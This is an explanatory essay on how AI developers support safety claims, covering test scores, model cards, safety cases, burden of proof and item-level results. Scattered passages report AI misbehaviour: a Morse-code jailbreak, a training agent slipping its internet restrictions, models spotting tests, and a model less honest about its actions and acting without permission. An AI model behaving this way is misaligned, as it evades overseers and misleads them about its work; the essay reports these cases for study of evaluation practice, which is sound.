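# Documenting AI Safety Claims: What Developers Must Show and What Aggregated Scores Hide

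## How a test result becomes a safety claim

Companies that build large AI models test them before release and publish their conclusions. Many of these conclusions are safety claims, which are statements that a model's risk is below some level, or that a dangerous ability is absent or contained. Much of the evidence comes from structured tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions or attempts a fixed set of tasks, each called an item. Developers describe the tests in a model report, the general term for documents that accompany a model, such as model cards, system cards and safety cards.

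*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test scores from safety claims by how the scores are used. A score of 62 per cent is descriptive, but it becomes part of a normative claim once someone uses it to argue that a model should be released, that it falls above or below a risk threshold, or that a safeguard is adequate. The paper's proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several steps separate a score on such a model from the safety claim based on it.

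### From 200 items to one sentence

A hypothetical developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It cannot test this directly, so its staff write 200 questions about faults in laboratory procedures. Graders mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and 124 (62 per cent) are right. The developer had set its threshold at 65 per cent, the average score of a group of trained biologists. The developer states in its model report that the model remains below its threshold for biological risk, and it releases the model.

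The complete record of a test includes each question, the instructions and tools the model had, its full answer and the mark. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every test run generates data of this sort, and evaluators routinely discard them once they have computed the overall score. Some information is already lost when an answer is marked, because a zero can stand for a wrong answer, a refusal or a software crash. Suppose that ten of the model's 76 failures were refusals. If the graders leave those ten out of the count, the score becomes 124 out of 190, or 65.3 per cent, which puts the model above the threshold. A file of item-level results would preserve the answers, whether the developer publishes it or gives it to an outside reviewer. The developer can at least state in the model report how the graders treated refusals.

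An average score hides which questions the model got right. If 50 of the 200 questions concern the step at which amateurs usually fail, the model could have got 45 or 31 of them right and still averaged 62 per cent, depending on its other answers. The average also omits sampling error. A conventional 95 per cent interval around 62 runs from about 55 to 69 for a test of this size, and the company's threshold falls within it. A small table in the model report could give a result and an interval for each topic, which researchers outside the company cannot reconstruct afterwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used average scores because item-level data were unavailable for many of the tests it was meant to cover.

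The invented company then compares the score with 65 per cent instead of asking directly whether the model would help people make weapons. Company policies mostly state their thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, sets one at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic adds that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts such policies, which typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, with risk management in aviation and nuclear power. The invented company therefore chose the figure of 65 itself, and it should give its reasons in its policy, or in the model report if the test is newer than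 the policy.

A published safety claim can omit the test score altogether. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond the company's most capable model. Because this claim is comparative, a reader needs the evidence on the other model, as well as the test results later in the same document, to weigh it. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers tend to disclose less where their claims matter most. They give the example of a statement that outside testers found no added weapons risk above a threshold, and write that developers almost never publish the test protocol or the rationale for such a threshold. They offer a typology but do not count cases, so they describe this tendency without measuring it.

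The release decision also involves factors that the 200 questions didn't test, such as filters on dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and the benefits the company expects. The fact that a model was released doesn't reveal these factors or any disagreement among the staff. A model report can explain some of the reasoning. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 outlines why the company considered release consistent with its policy.

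### The documents and their readers

Four types of document recur in this field. All come from the developer, and they differ in scope and in how often they appear.

| Document | What it covers | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model report | Tests and results for one model, usually published at release | Customers, researchers, regulators |
| Frontier framework | Thresholds for all the developer's models, and what the company will do when a model reaches one | The developer's own staff, regulators, investors |
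| Risk report | Abilities, threats and safeguards weighed together, across the models the developer has at a given date | Outside reviewers, policymakers, researchers |
| Transparency report | A shorter disclosure on a new model, which California law requires | The public, state authorities |

Frontier frameworks began as voluntary documents. According to a survey by the testing organisation METR, the first dates from September 2023 and twelve companies have one (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

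According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first framework committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The wording of a framework limits what it can mean to claim that a model is "below threshold". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. The highest score was 34 per cent and the median was 18 per cent, partly because thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores rate written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

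Risk reports are newer. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 to assess how far its systems pose catastrophic risks, given both their abilities and the protections around them. The company publishes these reports with some redactions and aims to have outsiders review them. The August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited it with disclosing much that the company was not obliged to, presuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Anthropic's Transparency Hub is much shorter, with a summary table for each model. The capabilities entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 only refers readers to a section of the system card.

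### From model cards to system cards

The model report descends from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which was presented at a conference in January 2019. The paper suggested that every released model carry a one-to-two-page record of its intended uses, test data and performance measures. Instead of a single score, the record would give "disaggregated" results, broken down by group and condition, with confidence intervals where possible.

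Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also missed a larger share of men's real smiles than of women's. A single accuracy figure would have shown neither error. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the women hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people hired in the factories were men.

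In their 2018 paper, Mitchell and colleagues warned that the model cards they proposed would be only as useful and accurate as their makers were honest. They doubted that standardisation could soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended outside audits as well.

System cards cover the product around the model as well as the model itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recounts that Meta formalised the concept on the grounds that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) observe that leading companies now cite test results in their model reports to support important claims about a frontier model's level of risk, with little consistency in the details they provide. The original template offers limited help with this, because it has no dedicated place for safety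 evaluations and does not tie each ability to a particular test, prompt and measure (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, *EvalCards*, 2025).

Model cards vary in what they cover and in how much detail they give. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90 per cent of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the cards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cluster by developer, and that a model's popularity explains less than one per cent of the variation in how deep its documentation goes.

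### Capabilities, safeguards and tendencies

The 200 laboratory questions test a capability, which is what the model can do when testers try to draw out its full ability. A low score supports the claim that the model is unable to cause a certain harm. Safeguard tests measure how well barriers such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring prevent misuse. Testers send disguised or manipulative requests and count how many get through. A good result supports the claim that misuse is difficult even though the model has the ability. Tests of tendencies, or propensities, measure what a model does when it has a choice, for example whether it deceives its user when deception would help it finish a task. A good result supports the claim that the model is unlikely to attempt harm of its own accord.

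*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates tests for dangerous capabilities from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. Stelling and colleagues list three matching arguments in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe): inability, control and alignment. A single report may contain evidence for all three. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers capabilities, safeguards and a broad assessment of the model's alignment.

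A safety claim can mislead when it uses one sort of result in place of another. If the invented developer ran its 200 questions with the refusals switched on, the 62 per cent figure reflects both the model's knowledge and its refusals. McCaslin and colleagues warn that results taken only from safeguarded models can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once users find a way around the safeguards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites one such workaround, discovered only after release, in which a system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code.

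General ability is also a poor guide to tendencies. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate a phone on a user's behalf. It measured how often they succeeded at ordinary tasks and, separately, how often they chose the safe action at a risky moment. The safety measure counted only cases in which the model produced a relevant action. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 were nearly level on ordinary tasks, at 53.0 and 52.8 per cent, but they chose the safe action in 88.0 and 31.4 per cent of the counted cases. Across all eight models, the correlation between the two measures was weak, at 0.239. Eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the safety gap between two equally able models is too large to dismiss easily.

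The evidence a developer needs also changes as models improve. For the risk that an AI system sabotages the organisation using it, Anthropic expects its safety argument to rest at first largely on the limits of what its models can do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects to add monitoring, internal restrictions and evidence about the models' tendencies.

### The test, the report and the conclusion

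Someone who doubts a safety claim may doubt that the test was good, that the developer reported it fully, or that the conclusion follows from the result. People often treat these doubts as one, but each requires different evidence to settle.

The quality of a test depends on its items and on how the testers ran them. It matters, for example, whether questions about laboratory faults capture what a would-be attacker lacks, and whether the model got the tools and time that a determined user would give it. Documenting every item doesn't improve a poor test, but it lets others notice that the test is poor.

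McCaslin and colleagues describe how OpenAI, when testing its o3 model, changed the multiple-choice questions in a public test of laboratory protocols to open-ended ones, to make the test harder and more realistic. This may well have improved the test, but outsiders cannot interpret the score, or compare it with results on the public version, unless the developer documents the change. The standard from McCaslin and colleagues covers only reporting, not the quality of the tests or the conclusions developers draw, so a model report could meet all its requirements and still support a false claim.

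*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is much less than helping a novice build a weapon. Treating a failed test as evidence of safety assumes that a model which does not show an ability under test probably cannot cause harm with it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies this assumption in many safety cases, and it does not hold when the testing is weak.

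Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for reasoning from a test to behaviour in use: enough trials to detect a difference that matters, test inputs that resemble real ones, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. Suppose the invented developer also sends 200 harmful requests and its safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate were one in a hundred, the safeguards would still stop all 200 about 13 per cent of the time. At one in a thousand, they would do so about 82 per cent of the time, so the result would do little to rule out that rate. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of seeing no failures below five per cent at the one-in-a-hundred rate, provided the trials are roughly independent. For rare and catastrophic failures, the required number soon exceeds what is practical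 to test.

Good test results may justify only a modest safety claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while evading oversight. The outside reviewers assessed how strongly the test results supported that claim, rather than whether the models had passed. On situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, they found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models do not reliably display the specific behaviours those tests measured.

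## What a safety claim must be supported by, and who carries the burden

The hypothetical developer with the 200 laboratory questions published one sentence claiming that its model remains below its threshold for biological risk. To judge this claim, a reader needs to know which model and which uses it covers, where the threshold lies, what the developer observed, and how those observations lead to the conclusion. The reader also needs to know the assumptions behind that reasoning and which findings would make the developer withdraw the claim.

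| Part | What the developer has to state | For the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which model, in what setting, for which users | The released version, behind the company's filters, for paying customers |
| Threshold | The level of ability or risk that matters, and the reason for it | 65 per cent, the average score of a group of trained biologists |
| Evidence | Tests and other observations, in enough detail to weigh them | 124 right answers out of 200 |
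| Argument | Why the evidence supports the conclusion | A model that finds fewer faults than biologists do would be little help to a novice |
| Assumptions | What must hold for the argument to work | The questions cover the steps at which amateurs fail, and the testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Conditions of failure | Findings that would overturn the claim | A new prompt or tool lifts the score above 65, or novices do much better with the model than without it |

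The argument is the weakest row here. The developer compares its model with trained biologists, but it is worried about novices. If novices can answer 30 per cent of the questions on their own, a model that answers 62 per cent could help them a great deal while still scoring below the experts. To fix this, the developer would need a different threshold, or a trial in which novices work with and without the model, rather than more questions.

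The scope of a safety claim is easy to overlook. A claim about a model behind filters does not cover the same model after a customer has retrained it, or when the company's own staff use it without the filters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released externally. In some cases it also covers internal use, but only for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

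Developers do best to decide before testing which results would count as failure, since almost any score can look reassuring afterwards. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues includes a falsification criterion of this kind.

### How engineers build a safety case

Older industries combine these parts in one document, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. British regulations of 1992 require safety cases for offshore energy installations, and the practice has spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings. In this tradition, the regulator sets goals and the company argues how its system meets them. The company has more freedom than it would under a fixed list of rules, but it also has to prove more.

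Engineers first describe the system and its setting. They then list the hazards (potential sources of harm) and the events through which each could hurt someone. For each hazard, they assess the risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. They remove the hazard if they can, and otherwise make the harm less likely or less severe. They track each hazard and the action against it in a log.

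A named risk owner has to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

The written argument connects all this to one top-level goal. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols in which a goal divides into smaller goals and each branch ends in a reference to data. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. Engineers revise the case from the start of design until the system goes out of use.

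Feakins and colleagues sketch such a diagram for a frontier model. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. This goal branches into two dangers, one that the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other that it only appears to share its developer's aims. Each branch covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

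For weapons knowledge, they reason in steps. The training data includes relevant material, and the dataset is too large to remove all of it. The developer therefore uses human ratings to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining problems, including that training on human ratings makes the model flatter its users more. In such a diagram, the invented developer's 200 questions would be one piece of data at the bottom of one branch.

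### Criticism of the AI versions

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a similar framework that year, and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme. Its researchers then wrote templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.

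Both founding papers justify the idea by its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reason holds only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods, and they find that most of the AI literature does not. Their main complaint is that the AI papers mostly rely on tests of a finished model and pay much less attention to earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data or whether to build a model whose reasoning humans cannot read. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at its propellers are one step among many.

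The critics also fault how the AI papers construct their arguments. In one template, evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no reasoning in between. Clymer and colleagues count a harm as catastrophic when it reaches billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only when the harm is that large, and who decides. They warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to approve a decision it has already made. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan.

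This criticism is fair to the published literature, but it concerns proposals and sketches, so it doesn't show how carefully any company works in private. Some of the researchers it criticizes had also anticipated parts of it. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their framework could extend to decisions about whether to continue training, and Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute discussed steps during development, though Feakins and colleagues consider that discussion thin. The critics' own diagram uses evidence from published research, so it doesn't show whether a developer could complete one for a real model.

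They also concede that severity is difficult to handle if a release carries even a negligible chance of human extinction, because the severity would appear to be infinite and multiplying it by the probability would give no usable answer. They fall back on requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". At an AI company, this leaves the risk owner, who profits from the release, to judge which further safety measures would be disproportionate.

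Ryan Greenblatt, writing on Redwood Research's blog in 2025, wanted developers to concentrate on collecting evidence and publish risk reports. He thought safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse. Dillon Bowen and colleagues also criticised safety cases, arguing that under a British defence standard a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues call that a misreading, since military safety work continues until equipment leaves service. They reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case gathers evidence throughout development. This answers only part of his concern, because an author whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence, however early the work begins, unless someone else has the task of arguing the opposite.

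### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has since proposed a procedure that begins before a model is finished and gives someone that opposing task. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

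A recent incident had given OpenAI reason to look at training. During a training task, one of its AI agents had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company had paused training of its most capable models. A safety case written only at release would have come too late for that incident.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the document has to cover how training shapes the model's behaviour and how the company confines and monitors the model. Staff look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and for signs that the model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour. They keep tamper-proof records of what the agents do. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

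A colleague who did not help write the case then looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report. The training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors and the company's internal oversight bodies get enough access to check the case. A newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause the affected runs. OpenAI promises to publish its findings on serious misalignment incidents.

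OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The post adds that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review these decisions, a weaker commitment than a compulsory review. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that these measures would be enough but judged them "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

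OpenAI also wants other companies to carry the burden. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. They left open how to enforce the limits. They favour basing them on a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. The values OpenAI has published for its own models come from internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

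### Safe until shown dangerous, or dangerous until ruled out

When each reviewer has a veto, a single unconvinced person can stop a training run, so doubt counts against the developer. Under the opposite rule, a developer may treat a model as safe until someone shows that it is dangerous. Lawyers discuss such rules as the burden of proof, and they distinguish who must produce evidence from who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

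The invented model scores 62 per cent, with an interval of about 55 to 69. Because that interval includes the threshold of 65, a critic cannot show that the model's true average exceeds the threshold, and the developer cannot show that it does not. The developer may therefore release the model without further safeguards if the critic bears the burden of proof, but must add safeguards or wait if the developer bears it.

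Who carries the burden of proof also affects how much testing a company wants to do. With 50 questions instead of 200, the interval around the same score of 62 per cent would widen to roughly 49 to 75, making danger harder to show. A company therefore benefits from a small test if its model is presumed safe until shown to be dangerous. If the company must instead rule danger out, it would need about 1,000 questions at that score to bring the top of the interval below 65.

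The developer is the natural party to produce the evidence because it holds the model, the training records and the unreleased versions. Buhl and colleagues start from the developer's duty to explain. A company policy quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* requires an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The EU's Code of Practice likewise requires signatories to justify why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

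It is harder to say which side should lose when the evidence is inconclusive, because presuming danger and presuming safety both lead to errors. Treating harmless models as dangerous delays useful products and blocks legitimate researchers. Treating a dangerous model as harmless can do irreversible damage, particularly once the public can download the model. Suppose an unguarded dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worth adding whenever the probability of danger exceeds about one per cent. Requiring proof of danger first would make sense only if the two mistakes were about equally harmful, or if safeguards were very burdensome.

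OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and the company has applied the stricter rule to both. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had launched a model with that designation. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It did not class the model as Critical until 1 September, so for more than three weeks it applied the controls because it could not rule the capability out.

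With GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, the tests had shown a problem, so either rule would have supported OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. According to thezvi's account of Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission.

Companies can apply different rules to different risks in the same document. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons and adds safeguards accordingly. On cyberattacks, it writes that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. This means that Anthropic searched and found nothing, but readers can't judge whether that rules anything out unless they know how likely the search was to find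 such capabilities if they existed.

### One claim in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card

In the same system card, Anthropic says its own measurements show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. This matters for safety because a company whose models speed up its own research has less time to understand each model before the next one arrives. Later evidence makes it possible to examine the claim closely.

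Anthropic can measure part of this by combining benchmark scores into an index and comparing how fast its models' index scores rise now with how fast they rose before. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimated speedup in the Opus 5.5 card was at least 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.7 times in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5.

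Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. In November, using Anthropic's index, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As Infobae explains, this figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included models Anthropic had not yet released.

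The estimate also depends on how it is calculated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different analyses of the benchmarks give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR warned that the index tracks easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

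The rest of Anthropic's sentence requires judgement. Someone must decide how long counts as "sustained" and work out how much is "AI-attributable" by estimating how fast the staff would have worked without AI, which nobody can observe. In informal polls, employees put their personal speedup at as much as 12 times, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of it.

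That share makes a large difference to the claim. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, less than a doubling. At the top of METR's interval, the same share gives about 2.4 times. Anthropic's sentence could therefore be accurate even on METR's later central estimate, but the evidence does not rule out a doubling. METR's data also run to October, so they cannot show that the sentence was wrong when Anthropic published it in September.

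People who know the evidence disagree about what it means for Anthropic's policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, compared her colleagues' report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic appears to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a separate analysis of where the company stands under its policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

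An outside reader cannot settle the disagreement. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and defended them as a trade-off. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important part of the argument.

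According to the card, external testing also produced findings consistent with Anthropic's determination. METR (2026), one of the outside testers, reports that its pre-release capability tests used five tasks and that it had access to the model over ten business days. Anthropic did not pay for the work and could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved. METR also states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its findings may well have been consistent with the company's claim but could not confirm it.

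### What 300 trials without a failure can establish

A safeguard test that finds no failures puts only an upper limit on the failure rate, even though a count of zero can look conclusive. The formula behind Kaur's figure of 299 prompts can also give this limit. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at five per cent and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 0.99 per cent for 300 trials. At any higher rate, a test of that size would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure.

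For large tests, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

| Trials with no failure | 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1 in 100 | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| 3 million | about 1 in a million | about 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit, not a forecast. After 300 clean trials, the true number could be zero or 10,000, and the test cannot distinguish between them. If one of the 300 trials had failed, the upper limit would be about 1.6 per cent.

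These figures hold only if the trials are independent. If the testers wrote their 300 prompts by rewording ten basic tricks, and all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, they have in effect run ten trials, and the upper limit is 26 per cent. The prompts must also represent the requests that the claim covers. Most people who use a chatbot never attack it, so the million uses in the table refer to a million attempts like those in the test. A random sample of prompts also doesn't reproduce the way real attackers keep trying until something works and then share it.

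Developers rarely depend on one barrier. OpenAI describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. If two barriers each let through one attempt in 100 and fail independently, only one in 10,000 gets past both. But a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the software that monitors it. If the same attempts get past both barriers, the combined rate is still one in 100. The developer has to test the barriers together, or explain why they would fail for different reasons.

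### Whether anyone can prove that danger is absent

One objection to the stricter default rule is that no finite test can show that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, so every developer would fail if ruling out danger required such proof. The table gives this objection some support.

Other industries allow for some risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that a nuclear plant can never eliminate the risk of a radiological spill. Its operator has to show that the risk is low enough in a stated setting, after stated precautions. An AI developer can similarly state the failure rate it wants to rule out and the confidence it requires. A few hundred trials without a failure are enough to rule out a rate of one in 100. For a rate of one in a million, testing alone is usually impractical, and the developer needs other evidence.

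A developer can support a safety claim with positive evidence that a model lacks an ability. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concludes that the model falls below its capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It cites weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in an earlier model and that Opus 5.5 still has. Repeated failure at a specific, necessary step is stronger evidence of inability than a search that found no sign of the ability, provided that better prompting or tools would not remove the failure.

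The objection is hardest to answer for a model that recognises when it is being tested. Its behaviour in tests then does not represent its behaviour in use, and running more trials does not help. The developer can instead base its safety claim on the barriers around the model. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, because it cannot yet fully rely on their alignment.

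A developer can also demand too much certainty of itself. If any remaining doubt justified a precautionary designation, the developer could say "we cannot rule it out" about every model, and the designation would no longer distinguish one model from another. It therefore has to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to rule a risk out.

However, if developers cannot prove absence, that also limits what they may assert. The invented company could write that its model scored 62 per cent, that the interval reaches 69, and that it has added safeguards because it cannot rule out a true average above 65, but it could not write that the model remains below the threshold.

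## What an average over test items hides, and what item-level results show

The 62 per cent in the invented company's model report is a mean, (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n*, where *s*ᵢ is the mark on question *i* and *n* is the number of questions. Each mark in that report was 1 or 0, but the same formula works for marks in between, for example when testers ask the same question 50 times and record the share of right answers.

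Many patterns of right and wrong answers give the same mean. There are 45 ways to get eight answers right on a ten-question test, and more than 10^56 ways to get 124 right on a 200-question test. The mean also gives every question equal weight, so a question about labelling samples counts as much as one about the step at which amateurs usually fail.

### Comparing two versions question by question

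Many safety claims compare one model with another. A developer may write that its new model is no more dangerous than the last one, or no worse at refusing harmful requests, and support this with the difference between their mean scores. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) instead subtracts the old score from the new one on each item and derives several measures from these changes.

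Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the old version of a model gets 800 right. The new version corrects 60 of the old mistakes but gets 40 questions wrong that the old version got right. It therefore gets 820 right, raising the mean from 80 to 82 per cent.

| Measure | How to calculate it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | Average of all the item changes | +2 points |
| Total gains | Sum of the improvements, divided by all items | 6 points |
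| Total losses | Sum of the declines, divided by all items | 4 points |
| Instability | Average size of the change, ignoring its direction | 10 points |
| Worst-tail degradation | Average decline among the tenth of items that changed for the worse most | 40 points |
| Persistent failures | Items wrong in both versions | 140 questions |

The net change is gains minus losses, and instability is gains plus losses. Publishing both therefore shows how much movement has cancelled out.

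These measures do not show whether the 40 broken answers have anything in common. To find out, someone has to label the questions by topic. Suppose 50 of them concern dangerous combinations of medicines, and the old version got 45 of these right. If 30 of the 40 breaks are among these questions and the new version fixes none of the others, it gets only 15 right, and the score for the category drops from 90 to 30 per cent. The score on the other 950 questions rises from 79.5 to 84.7 per cent. A hospital that chose the new version for its higher overall score would get much worse answers about dangerous combinations of medicines.

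The drop in this category is also better established than the overall improvement. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a fix or a break, a split at least as uneven as the overall 60 to 40 would occur about six per cent of the time, and one as uneven as this category's 30 to 0 would occur less than once in 500 million times. Chance would be a very poor explanation for the drop even if someone had picked this category as the worst of 20.

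For a dangerous ability, the developer should look for concentrated gains instead. The invented model might have answered 31 of the 50 questions on the critical step correctly, and its successor might answer 45. If the successor also loses 14 correct answers elsewhere, it still scores 62 per cent. The company could then truthfully report an unchanged score, even though the new model is much better at the critical step.

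A comparison can also miss failures that stay the same. Reynolds constructs three cases of 100 items, all with a net change of zero. In one, no item changes. In another, 50 items improve by 0.2 and 50 decline by 0.2, which the instability measure detects. In the remaining case, ten items have an expected loss of 0.8 both before and after, and no item changes, so every measure of change is zero, as it would be without those failures. Reynolds simulated data of this kind and estimated a worst-tail change of 0.0013 and an expected loss of 0.79 in the worst tenth of items. A claim that a model is no worse than its predecessor can therefore be true even if the model keeps all its predecessor's worst failures. Finding them requires the absolute results on those items.

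### Separating real changes from chance

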